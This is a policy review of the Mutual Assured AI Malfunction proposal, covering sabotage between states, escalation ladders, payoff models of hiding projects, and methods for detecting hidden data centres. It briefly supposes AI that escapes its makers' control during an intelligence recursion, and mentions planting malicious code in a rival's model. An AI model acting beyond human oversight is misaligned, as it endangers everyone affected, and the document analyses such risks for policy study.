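# Sabotage threats against AGI projects, and the objection that they encourage hiding, hardening and racing

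## The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states, in which any country that tried to dominate the others through advanced AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and economic competition between states, but most of the debate has been about the threat of sabotage.

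It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such AI would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### Why a rival's lead looks dangerous either way

On this account, a state should fear the gap between its own AI and a rival's. A few months' lead may mean only somewhat better software, but it could matter far more once AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", to distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. A large number of AI systems doing research at machine speed might turn a small lead into a decisive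 advantage that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist.

If the leading state keeps control of what it builds, Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to develop new weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Promises would not help much. Russia, they point out, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

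The leading state might instead lose control of its AI. During a recursion, AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors, with few people overseeing them, and the result might obey nobody. It would then endanger its makers, their allies and their enemies. A rival's bid therefore threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control or loses it, and the state need not work out which will happen before it acts. If a government convinces its rivals that it has solved the control problem, they will worry less about a loss of control but more about how it would use an AI it controls.

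Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that such a gap will open. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they observed in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could very likely steal a model it wanted, and that nuclear powers could probably harden their arsenals against an AI-enabled first strike. A reader sympathetic to MAIM replied beneath the article that if research accelerates, a constant lag in months becomes a growing lag in capability. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how fast research accelerates. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney writes that rivals will learn of the recursion too late if it runs too fast, but nobody will get far enough ahead to justify an attack if it runs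 too slowly. He thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond.

### The escalation ladder

A maiming attack is any attack that aims to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues place such attacks on an escalation ladder, which orders responses from mild to severe. Espionage, the lowest rung, does no damage itself but lets the threatening state learn what its rival is building and how far the work has got. Next comes covert sabotage, which might degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Above that are overt cyberattacks that disrupt the work, and then physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

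David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives two reasons in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) for escalating gradually. The developing state gets a chance to back down at each step, and the threatening state can find out whether a milder measure is enough before it tries a harsher one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a small act of sabotage shows the other side that it has crossed a limit that talks failed to make clear.

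The lower rungs of the ladder are close to what states already do. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI companies, and military cyber units prepare in peacetime to disrupt rivals' networks. A missile strike on a data centre would be a much larger departure from normal practice. Delaney, whose version of the ladder goes up to nuclear weapons, expects China to be much less willing to take the last step than the first. The middle rungs also carry risks. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

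### Denial, punishment and red lines

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening bad consequences, and strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond failure, such as economic sanctions after an invasion, so that the aggressor ends up worse off even if the act succeeds. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, because it threatens to make the AI project fail. The threats to non-AI assets at the top of the ladder are punishment.

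Much of the later argument depends on the difference between denial and punishment. A state can weaken a denial threat by hiding or hardening its project, but fortifying a data centre does not protect the rest of its economy from punishment. Punishment is also the more dangerous threat to carry out, and MIRI warns that MAIM would have to rely on it if sabotage could only delay a project.

A red line is the act or threshold that triggers the response. Hendrycks's main candidate is the intelligence recursion. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and predicted that this would take months and that rivals could both discern and disrupt it. Abecassis tests the idea against seven conditions:

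- nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line
- the threatening state can monitor the line
- it can communicate the line clearly
- it has a credible ability to act
- it has a credible will to act
- the threatened cost exceeds what the other side could gain
- the other side responds to costs and benefits

Recursion does badly on the first two. It comes so late that a rival would have little margin for error. A state can also approach it gradually, which strategists call salami slicing, because each generation of AI tools speeds up human researchers a little more and no single improvement looks like a breach.

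Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down the US power grid. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would know about a blackout, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company's data centres. The threatening state would have to detect it before the wording of the line mattered.

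### Prevention in place of retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state retaliates only after it is attacked. Each side keeps a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither gains by attacking first. MAIM calls for action earlier, when a project looks dangerous but its owner has not yet used it against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that the parallel with MAD was meant as a teaching aid and that their argument depends little on it.

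Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues in his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would institutionalise the first strike.

Protective measures therefore have opposite effects in the two systems. A nuclear power that put its missiles in submarines made its retaliation more certain and the balance more stable. MAIM works only if AI projects stay exposed, so a state that buries or scatters its data centres undermines it in roughly the way a reliable missile shield would have undermined MAD.

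Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation close to certain, including an unmistakable trigger, timely warning, a known attacker and weapons that would almost surely get through. They find none of the seven clearly present in the AI case. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges a preventive system by the standards of a retaliatory one. Sabotage doesn't require an arsenal that survives attack, and it doesn't require attribution, because it can stop a project even if nobody learns the cause. They are right about those two features. Warning and the likelihood of success are harder to dismiss, since a state can't stop a project it doesn't know about or can't damage. A sympathetic reader commenting on the Wildeford and Delaney article conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. The reader thought neither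 problem was pressing while security is poor and frontier data centres are few, but that both will eventually need attention.

### Is MAIM a forecast or a policy?

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims about MAIM that people often conflate. The first is that MAIM is already the default, because states can spy on and cripple one another's AI projects and have strong reasons to do so. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect an attack, whether or not any agreement has been signed. Hendrycks and Khoja list the supporting facts: frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could bury its data centres, but the paper treats the expense and delay as daunting.

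The second claim is that states can keep this situation stable, mainly by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by letting rivals see enough to avoid mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja present the result as a temporary arrangement that would hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to one they can verify.

On the first claim, the vulnerability of AI projects is better established than the behaviour it is supposed to produce. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 TIME op-ed by the same authors, was more cautious than the paper, predicting that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. MIRI asks why, if the logic already holds, nobody has seen threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. It may be that no project has yet come close enough to the line, or that covert sabotage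 has left no public trace, but neither possibility is evidence for the claim.

Governments have at least heard about the underlying fear. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might give whoever got it first a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to the arrival of AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. This lends some support to the idea that belief in a decisive lead encourages escalation. It does not amount to a policy of sabotage, and in early 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in such terms. American officials assumed that they were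 ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model.

Delaney made the best-known attempt to put numbers on the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone reaches superintelligence. If China does come to expect this, there is about a 60% chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, about a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore roughly 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement. Delaney counts evasion through underground data centres and dispersed training as a reason to doubt the third step. It also makes the second less likely, since an attack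 on a well-protected project may delay it by much less than six months.

What MAIM's supporters have to answer for depends on whether it is a forecast or a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that complaints about MAIM are often complaints about the race to superintelligence in general, which would bring spying, panic and attacks even without Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposed MAIM. Superintelligence Strategy says in its answers to common questions that it does not advocate attacks, but it also calls for states to prepare and signal the threat. The Center for AI Safety's political arm published a statement urging policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Supporters do not have to answer for hiding and hardening that rivals would do anyway, but they do have to answer for any further hiding that comes from announcing the threat and building the means to carry it out.

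### Enforcing a treaty by force

The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky's proposed treaty and MAIM would both use force against data centres, and both depend on finding them. The treaty's signatories would have stopped their own frontier projects and would be enforcing a published rule that also applied to them, so a strike would not put them ahead in a race. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, and it may be running a project of its own at the time. A country that holds back under the treaty knows that the other members have committed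 to do the same, whereas under MAIM it has only its own threats to restrain its rivals. The treaty would still coerce countries that never signed, and they would have strong reason to hide their projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that treaties without force behind them would last. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the most likely route to an enforceable treaty, since wary states will not agree to stop unless they can detect and block cheating. MIRI has proposed a middle course that keeps the threat but moves the red line back to making advanced chips or amassing large amounts of AI computing power, which rivals could monitor more easily than the behaviour of software. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers.

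### The debate since March 2025

The main exchanges run as follows.

- **13 March 2025:** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that the threat might not deter and could create a hair-trigger standoff.
- **11 April 2025:** MIRI finds the red lines too late and too hard to monitor.
- **2025, between the RAND commentary and September:** Wildeford and Delaney contend that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work.
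- **14 August 2025:** Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals can observe each other's progress reliably.
- **22 September 2025:** Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics.
- **9 December 2025:** Delaney reviews the arguments on both sides.
- **Early 2026:** Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative.
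- **27 April 2026:** Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also of RAND, advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and neither restrict the race nor count on winning it.

A recurring objection is that threatening sabotage could drive the most dangerous projects into hiding and speed them up, when it was meant to slow them. A state that learns its rivals may sabotage its AI project can abandon it, as MAIM's supporters hope, but it can also conceal the work, disperse it over many sites, harden those sites against attack, or hurry to finish before the attack comes. Each of these responses leaves the threatening state with less information, less confidence in its means of sabotage, or less time, and so gives it a reason to strike sooner and on weaker evidence. MAIM's supporters do not deny that these options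 exist. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on the Wildeford and Delaney article called several of them attractive and added another, threatening all-out retaliation against anyone who tries sabotage.

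## Why a threat of sabotage can reward evasion

In a March 2025 commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting a project has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses the programme either way. Since stopping makes that loss certain and sabotage might fail, the state may as well continue in whatever way makes sabotage least likely to work.

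A state would lose more from a missile strike than from stopping short of an intelligence recursion, because a strike would destroy its chips along with the project. If it stopped, it could keep using its data centres for ordinary AI. The RAND argument applies better to covert interference with a training run, which leaves the hardware intact. That is awkward for MAIM, because covert interference is low on the escalation ladder, among the measures that states are most likely to use.

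### The conditions that evasion attacks

Evasion undermines at least three of the seven conditions for deterrence that Abecassis set out for MIRI. Concealment stops the threatening state from monitoring the red line. Dispersal and hardening weaken that state's ability to carry out the threat. Any of these measures also makes the threatened harm less likely to outweigh the expected gain, since a government gives less weight to harm it will probably avoid. Evasion also weakens the will to act, though less directly. A state that can't reach a buried site by covert means has to consider missiles or attacks on other assets, and its rivals may doubt that it would go so far.

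Deterrence requires the other side to respond to incentives, and so does evasion. A government that hides its project has believed the threat and found the easiest way around it. The objection therefore does not depend on leaders being reckless, and it applies most strongly to the calculating states that deterrence theory normally assumes.

Superintelligence Strategy predicts that the threat will bring hidden work into the open by giving states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to see whether a rival has crossed a red line before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it gains that visibility only after the threat has succeeded. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. But states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail, and Abecassis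 adds that any transparency obtained by coercion would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

A state developing AGI can deter attacks by protecting its project. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a state can avert an attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering the would-be attacker something better than attacking. Mueller classes hardening and concealment as denial, which deters an attack by making it likely to fail. MAIM also relies mostly on denial, but to deter the project rather than an attack on it. Retaliation is a poor substitute when the attack is covert, because the victim may not know whom to punish, so a developing state has to rely more on protecting itself when sabotage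 is harder to trace.

### A worked example

Suppose that a project costs a state 10 to run and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, while staying out is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, an open project has a 20% chance of earning 100, so the state gains 20 on average, or 10 after the cost. Sabotage alone deters the project only if it works more than 90% of the time, because below that rate the expected return exceeds the cost.

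If the state hides the project, it spends another 15 and cuts the success rate of sabotage to 50%. It then gets 50 on average and spends 25 in total, so the hidden project is worth 25, more than twice as much as the open one. The threat has made the project more expensive, but it has also given the state a reason to hide it.

The threatening state could add a punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other assets. Suppose the punishment costs the developing state 20 and follows whenever sabotage succeeds. The value of the open project falls to −6, so a sensible government would abandon it. But the hidden project is still worth 15, so the threat leads the government to hide the project rather than stop it. Only a punishment above 50 would make hiding unprofitable as well. Since a punishment of 12.5 is enough to deter the open project, a threatening state that judged its threat by the projects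 it could see might settle for a quarter of the punishment it needed.

Assuming that a country is punished only if sabotage succeeds may somewhat overstate the benefits of evasion. A threatening state that found a bunker it could not damage might still impose sanctions. Hardening would then protect the chips but not the country's economy, and only concealment would offer a way to avoid both sabotage and sanctions.

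The example favors MAIM in another respect, since it assumes that successful sabotage ends the project. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other and kept building at a slower pace. Abecassis calls this a limited sample, but had yet to see a scenario in which sabotage or even missile strikes halted development. If a sabotaged project arrives late but still delivers 40 of its 100, an open project is worth 30 even when sabotage always succeeds. No success rate would then deter it,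 and the threatening state would have to rely on punishment instead.

Real governments don't simply maximise average returns. Abecassis allows that a cautious government might refuse a gamble that will probably fail, even if the average return is good, and counts this in MAIM's favour. Such caution does much more to deter the open project, which fails four times in five, than the hidden one. A government that insisted on at least even odds would reject the open project and accept the hidden one. The same caution would lead it to spend money on protection, much as it leads people to buy insurance.

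### When staying out is dangerous

MAIM's own premises make it unlikely that a state loses nothing by staying out, as the example has assumed so far, because a rival's success could mean subjugation or worse. If the developing state expects its rival to go ahead and values that outcome at −100, then staying out is worth −100, and so is a failed project, before counting the money spent on it. Success is still worth 100, so the gap between success and failure grows from 100 to 200.

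With no punishment, the open project is worth −70 and the hidden one −25, and both are better than staying out. Sabotage now has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the open project, and the punishment needed to stop the hidden one rises from 50 to 150.

| Case | Stay out | Open project | Hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage only | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Sabotage and a punishment of 20 | 0 | −6 | 15 |
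| Sabotage and a punishment of 50 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Rival expected to win, sabotage only | −100 | −70 | −25 |
| Rival expected to win, punishment of 20 | −100 | −86 | −35 |

Wildeford and Delaney expect that if China's leaders believed the United States was heading for world domination, they would be inclined to speed up their own AI development while also threatening to sabotage the American project. Abecassis sees a related problem when private firms develop the AI. A government might let its firms continue towards superintelligence because it feared that any interference would ruin its chance of winning.

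MAIM's supporters can answer that a state staying out of the race can still sabotage its rivals. If it can stop an open rival 80% of the time, its expected loss from staying out is 20 rather than 100. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that states race to stay ahead, so mutual deterrence would remove much of their reason to race by slowing both sides at once.

The answer holds while both projects remain exposed. If the rival hides its project and sabotage works only half the time, the expected loss from staying out rises from 20 to 50. The punishment needed to keep a state from hiding its own project then rises from 70 to 100, assuming that a state whose project succeeds has nothing more to fear. One side's evasion therefore makes evasion more attractive to the other, even if neither wanted a race at the start. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became highly resistant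 to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on ballistic attack alone, which it considers dangerously unstable.

Mueller's third approach, positive inducement, would change the calculation by raising the value of staying out. In the original example, a reward worth more than 25 would make staying out better than the hidden project without any punishment. Combined with a punishment of 20, the reward would need to exceed only 15. But a state might take the reward and hide the project anyway, so the bargain depends on someone being able to check for hidden projects.

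### Formal models of preventive attack

The payoff example doesn't show when an attacker would strike or what the attacker would conclude if it detected nothing. Political scientists and economists have studied both questions with models of a state that might build nuclear weapons and a rival that might attack first.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), model a state that decides whether to arm and a rival that can go to war before the new weapons change the balance of power. If the rival observes the decision perfectly, the threat of war deters any large and rapid build-up, and peace holds. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish its weapons before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. The model thus supports MAIM's central hope, that the threat of sabotage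 will deter AGI projects, only when rivals can see those projects. When projects can be hidden, it supports the objection that the threat encourages evasion.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, extend the analysis over time. In each period, one state can invest in a weapons programme, while the other gets only imperfect signals of its progress. In the version they work through in their online appendix, the programme has an early stage and a final stage, and the watching state sometimes learns which one it has reached. No agreement restrains either side. If the programme produces a weapon, everyone learns immediately, and an attack no longer makes sense.

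Under those assumptions, the developing state always invests when it can, even though reaching the final stage exposes it to attack. The watching state tolerates the programme until success seems close. It attacks if it learns that the programme has entered the final stage, provided that losing bargaining power would be worse than war. It may also attack after a long enough run of uninformative signals, because the programme is then more likely to have advanced undetected.

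The appendix gives a formula for this growing suspicion. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of entering the final stage in each period and, once there, a 10% chance per period of producing a weapon. If the watching state last knew for certain that the programme was in its early stage, the probability that the programme has reached the final stage rises to about 18% after one period of silence, 43% after three and 59% after five. In this model, concealment delays the attack but does not remove the danger of one, because the watching state grows more suspicious with each silent period.

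Bas and Coe also find that delaying a programme, or monitoring it better, may encourage proliferation. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of their article, better intelligence helps the watching state catch more programmes near completion, but also reassures it when a programme has made little progress. The watching state then relaxes, which gives the programme another chance to advance. Sabotage that only delays an AI project could have a similar effect if the threatening state concluded that it still had plenty of time.

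The evidence on nuclear programmes fits the model's prediction that attackers wait. According to the same summary, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found preventive attacks in about 6% of those where the programme seemed less than four years from success, against 1.9% where success seemed further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely in the near cases. Attacks were still rare in both groups. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that attacks would be more common there because superintelligence would threaten a rival far more than one additional nuclear power does.

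The model also applies imperfectly to AI because it fixes the quality of the watching state's information, so the developing state cannot make its programme harder to see. In the model, outsiders learn at once when a project succeeds, but they might not with an AI project.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a small power that can choose what others see. It decides whether to invest in advanced weapons and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power, already armed, decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who would never attack, a hawk who would always attack, or an opportunist who attacks only a weak target. The small power may also be what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning more likely to share its weapons with terrorists.

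If inspections show that the small power is unarmed, the opportunist attacks. The small power expects this, so a rule of full disclosure gives it a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about its weapons gives it some protection even if it is unarmed, so it has less need to build them. Saddam Hussein's Iraq seems to have relied on this kind of doubt in the late 1990s.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose half the possible leaders of the big power are opportunists and a fifth are hawks. The small power loses 10 if attacked, or 6 if it has weapons. With inspections, both opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed small power, so its expected loss is 7. Only hawks attack an armed one, so its expected loss is 1.2, as long as having weapons does not make it look crazy. Successful arming is therefore worth 5.8. Without inspections, the big power cannot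 tell whether the small power is armed, so weapons do not change the chance of attack and are worth at most 2.8. If arming were certain to succeed, a programme that costs more than 2.8 but less than 5.8 would go ahead only with inspections.

Ambiguity has a drawback in this model, because some opportunists attack a small power that turns out to be armed. If this happens often enough, the small power may prefer to disclose its weapons. But it can also have reason to stay silent, since revealing them might persuade the big power that it is the crazy type.

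The incentive to attack under MAIM is the reverse of the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model, so their finding that secrecy can reduce arming counts less against the objection than it first appears to. In their model, an opportunist attacks a state that has no weapons and leaves alone one that does, so doubt about whether a state is armed deters attack. Under MAIM, doubt invites attack, because a state with a promising project should expect sabotage and a state with no dangerous project should be safe. The exception would be a project that might already have succeeded. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike, and a rival unsure whether it had done so might hesitate.

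The commitment problem in the model applies more easily to AI. The big power cannot credibly promise to leave the small power alone if inspections reveal weakness, which makes disclosure dangerous. A state that opened its AI projects to inspection would likewise have to trust its rivals not to use what they learned to plan sabotage or, if they saw it was far behind, to press their advantage.

### Is making a rival pay enough?

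In reply to the RAND argument, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If sabotage threats focus on especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state may choose safer ones. And if it hardens its project while ignoring warnings and offers to negotiate, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of hostile intent and can decide what to do next.

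In the example, hiding is worthwhile at a cost of 15 because it increases the expected return by 30. If hiding cost more than 30, a state facing sabotage alone would prefer to work in the open. If it also faced a punishment of 20, it would do best to stay out, because the open project would then have a negative expected return. Each extra point that hiding costs in this example lowers the punishment needed for deterrence by two, until hiding stops being the better option. A threat whose punishment is too weak to deter a state may therefore succeed if burying or scattering a data centre becomes costly enough.

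Time could matter even more than money. A project slowed by hiding may finish after its rivals, which would make the prize smaller. Suppose that hiding reduces the value of success from 100 to 60. The hidden project is now worth 5, less than the open one, and a punishment of 20 would deter both. Hiding loses its advantage once the delay destroys more than 30% of the prize. Delaney makes a similar point about the United States, which might defend its AI projects successfully but give China time to catch up. The argument is weaker if both sides hide and slow down, because then neither falls behind.

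The claim that hardening reveals hostile intent is less convincing. It can apply only to protection that rivals can see, so it doesn't cover a state that succeeds in hiding its project. Visible protection also has innocent explanations, since any government would want to guard valuable AI against thieves and accidents. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry to make a first strike less tempting. A rival that followed this advice for the same reason would look belligerent to a government that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning.

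Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an unrestrained race, but a state could also prepare sabotage without announcing it. Suppose a developer that expects no attack works in the open, and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. If it knows of the threat, it hides, and the rate falls to 50%. Announcing the threat then improves the odds of stopping a project only if it persuades more than 60% of would-be developers not to start. Below that, silence stops more projects, though it also means carrying out more attacks. Defenders of MAIM would say that states already expect sabotage, so an announcement tells them little. If so, the announcement cannot add much deterrence either, although it might still help by making clear which projects are safe from sabotage.

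### The odds that the threat holds

Evasion makes a damaging Chinese attack and an American retreat less likely. It also weakens the first step behind Delaney's 25% estimate, which is China's fear of American superintelligence. That fear depends partly on China being able to follow American progress, which Delaney expects because Chinese espionage is good and American security is weak. Better concealment would make American progress harder to follow.

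Delaney calls the three steps largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each step's probability is conditional on the steps before it. The weakness is in the estimates. If evasion lowered the probabilities of the second and third steps from 60% to 40% each, the result would be about 11%. Delaney also notes that the steps influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. An American government that expected to be attacked and to back down might decide not to race, or at least not to race "visibly". Delaney's qualification leaves open the possibility of a hidden project.

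The 25% in Delaney's second step counts cases in which attacks cause a delay. It leaves out cases in which the threat works without anyone carrying it out, though that outcome would satisfy MAIM's supporters. Evasion also does not defeat every form of sabotage that Delaney considers. China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States would then be unsure whether it could trust the model with military tasks, even if the model were kept in a bunker.

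Delaney thinks that even if the threat slows AI development at first, whether it lasts for years or decades depends on verification. A state that cannot confirm that its rival is holding back has reason to attempt a secret breakout before the rival does.

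## Hiding a project from a rival

A state that wants to hide an AI project from its rivals can conceal a data centre, what it uses a known data centre for, or how capable the resulting models are. A building leaves far more evidence than a model does. A rival that threatens sabotage needs some knowledge of all three, because it has to know where to strike, whether the work there is dangerous and how long it can safely wait.

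### The existence of a site

Most research on finding undeclared data centres concerns treaties, since anyone who proposes a limit on AI development has to explain how the parties would catch cheats. A state threatening sabotage could use many of the same methods, but it would not have help from its rival's electricity companies or chip dealers.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with technical annexes. Public satellite images already show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants that use similar amounts of power, and it is unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried lines, according to the proposal.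 Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group maps large data centres, lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation as features to look for from above. Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables still come out of it.

Satellite images are particularly useful for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with what companies announced. In April 2025, the developer of a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, declared its steel structures complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate a capacity of 200 to 500 MW. The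 published figure was 300 MW. Outsiders can therefore date a project's construction fairly precisely and estimate its capacity roughly.

Analysts already knew where both of those sites were. According to the same study, images alone probably can't reveal even a huge data centre from scratch, because the buildings look too much like other large buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic about finding sites above 10 MW, which is enough power to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.) It relies on a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, this is one open-source analysis. Picking data centres out of a prepared sample is also easier than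 searching a country the size of China. But intelligence agencies may have methods that no open study reflects.

Cooling equipment makes large data centres much harder to hide than small ones. A 10 MW data centre fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out.

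| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tower arrays or large chiller plants | Reliable in Clymer's sample |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

Heat may help distinguish data centres from other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. Commercial thermal images are improving. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves its use on data centres to future research.

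Electricity records would show the same steadiness, which would stand out because most commercial buildings use much less power at night. For large sites, the number of candidates is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. An analyst would also have to include cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock. But only a country's own utilities hold such records, so a rival would have to steal them.

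A different approach is to count the chips and trace them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million H100s in one place would be about five times as powerful as Google's Omaha site, which *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists at 199,000 H100-equivalents.

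Sales records are also least reliable for the buyers who matter most. American rules require exporters to trace chips through the supply chain to the final user, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that enforcement still has gaps and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres also contain many other specialised components, whose suppliers could reveal a hidden site through public statements or private records.

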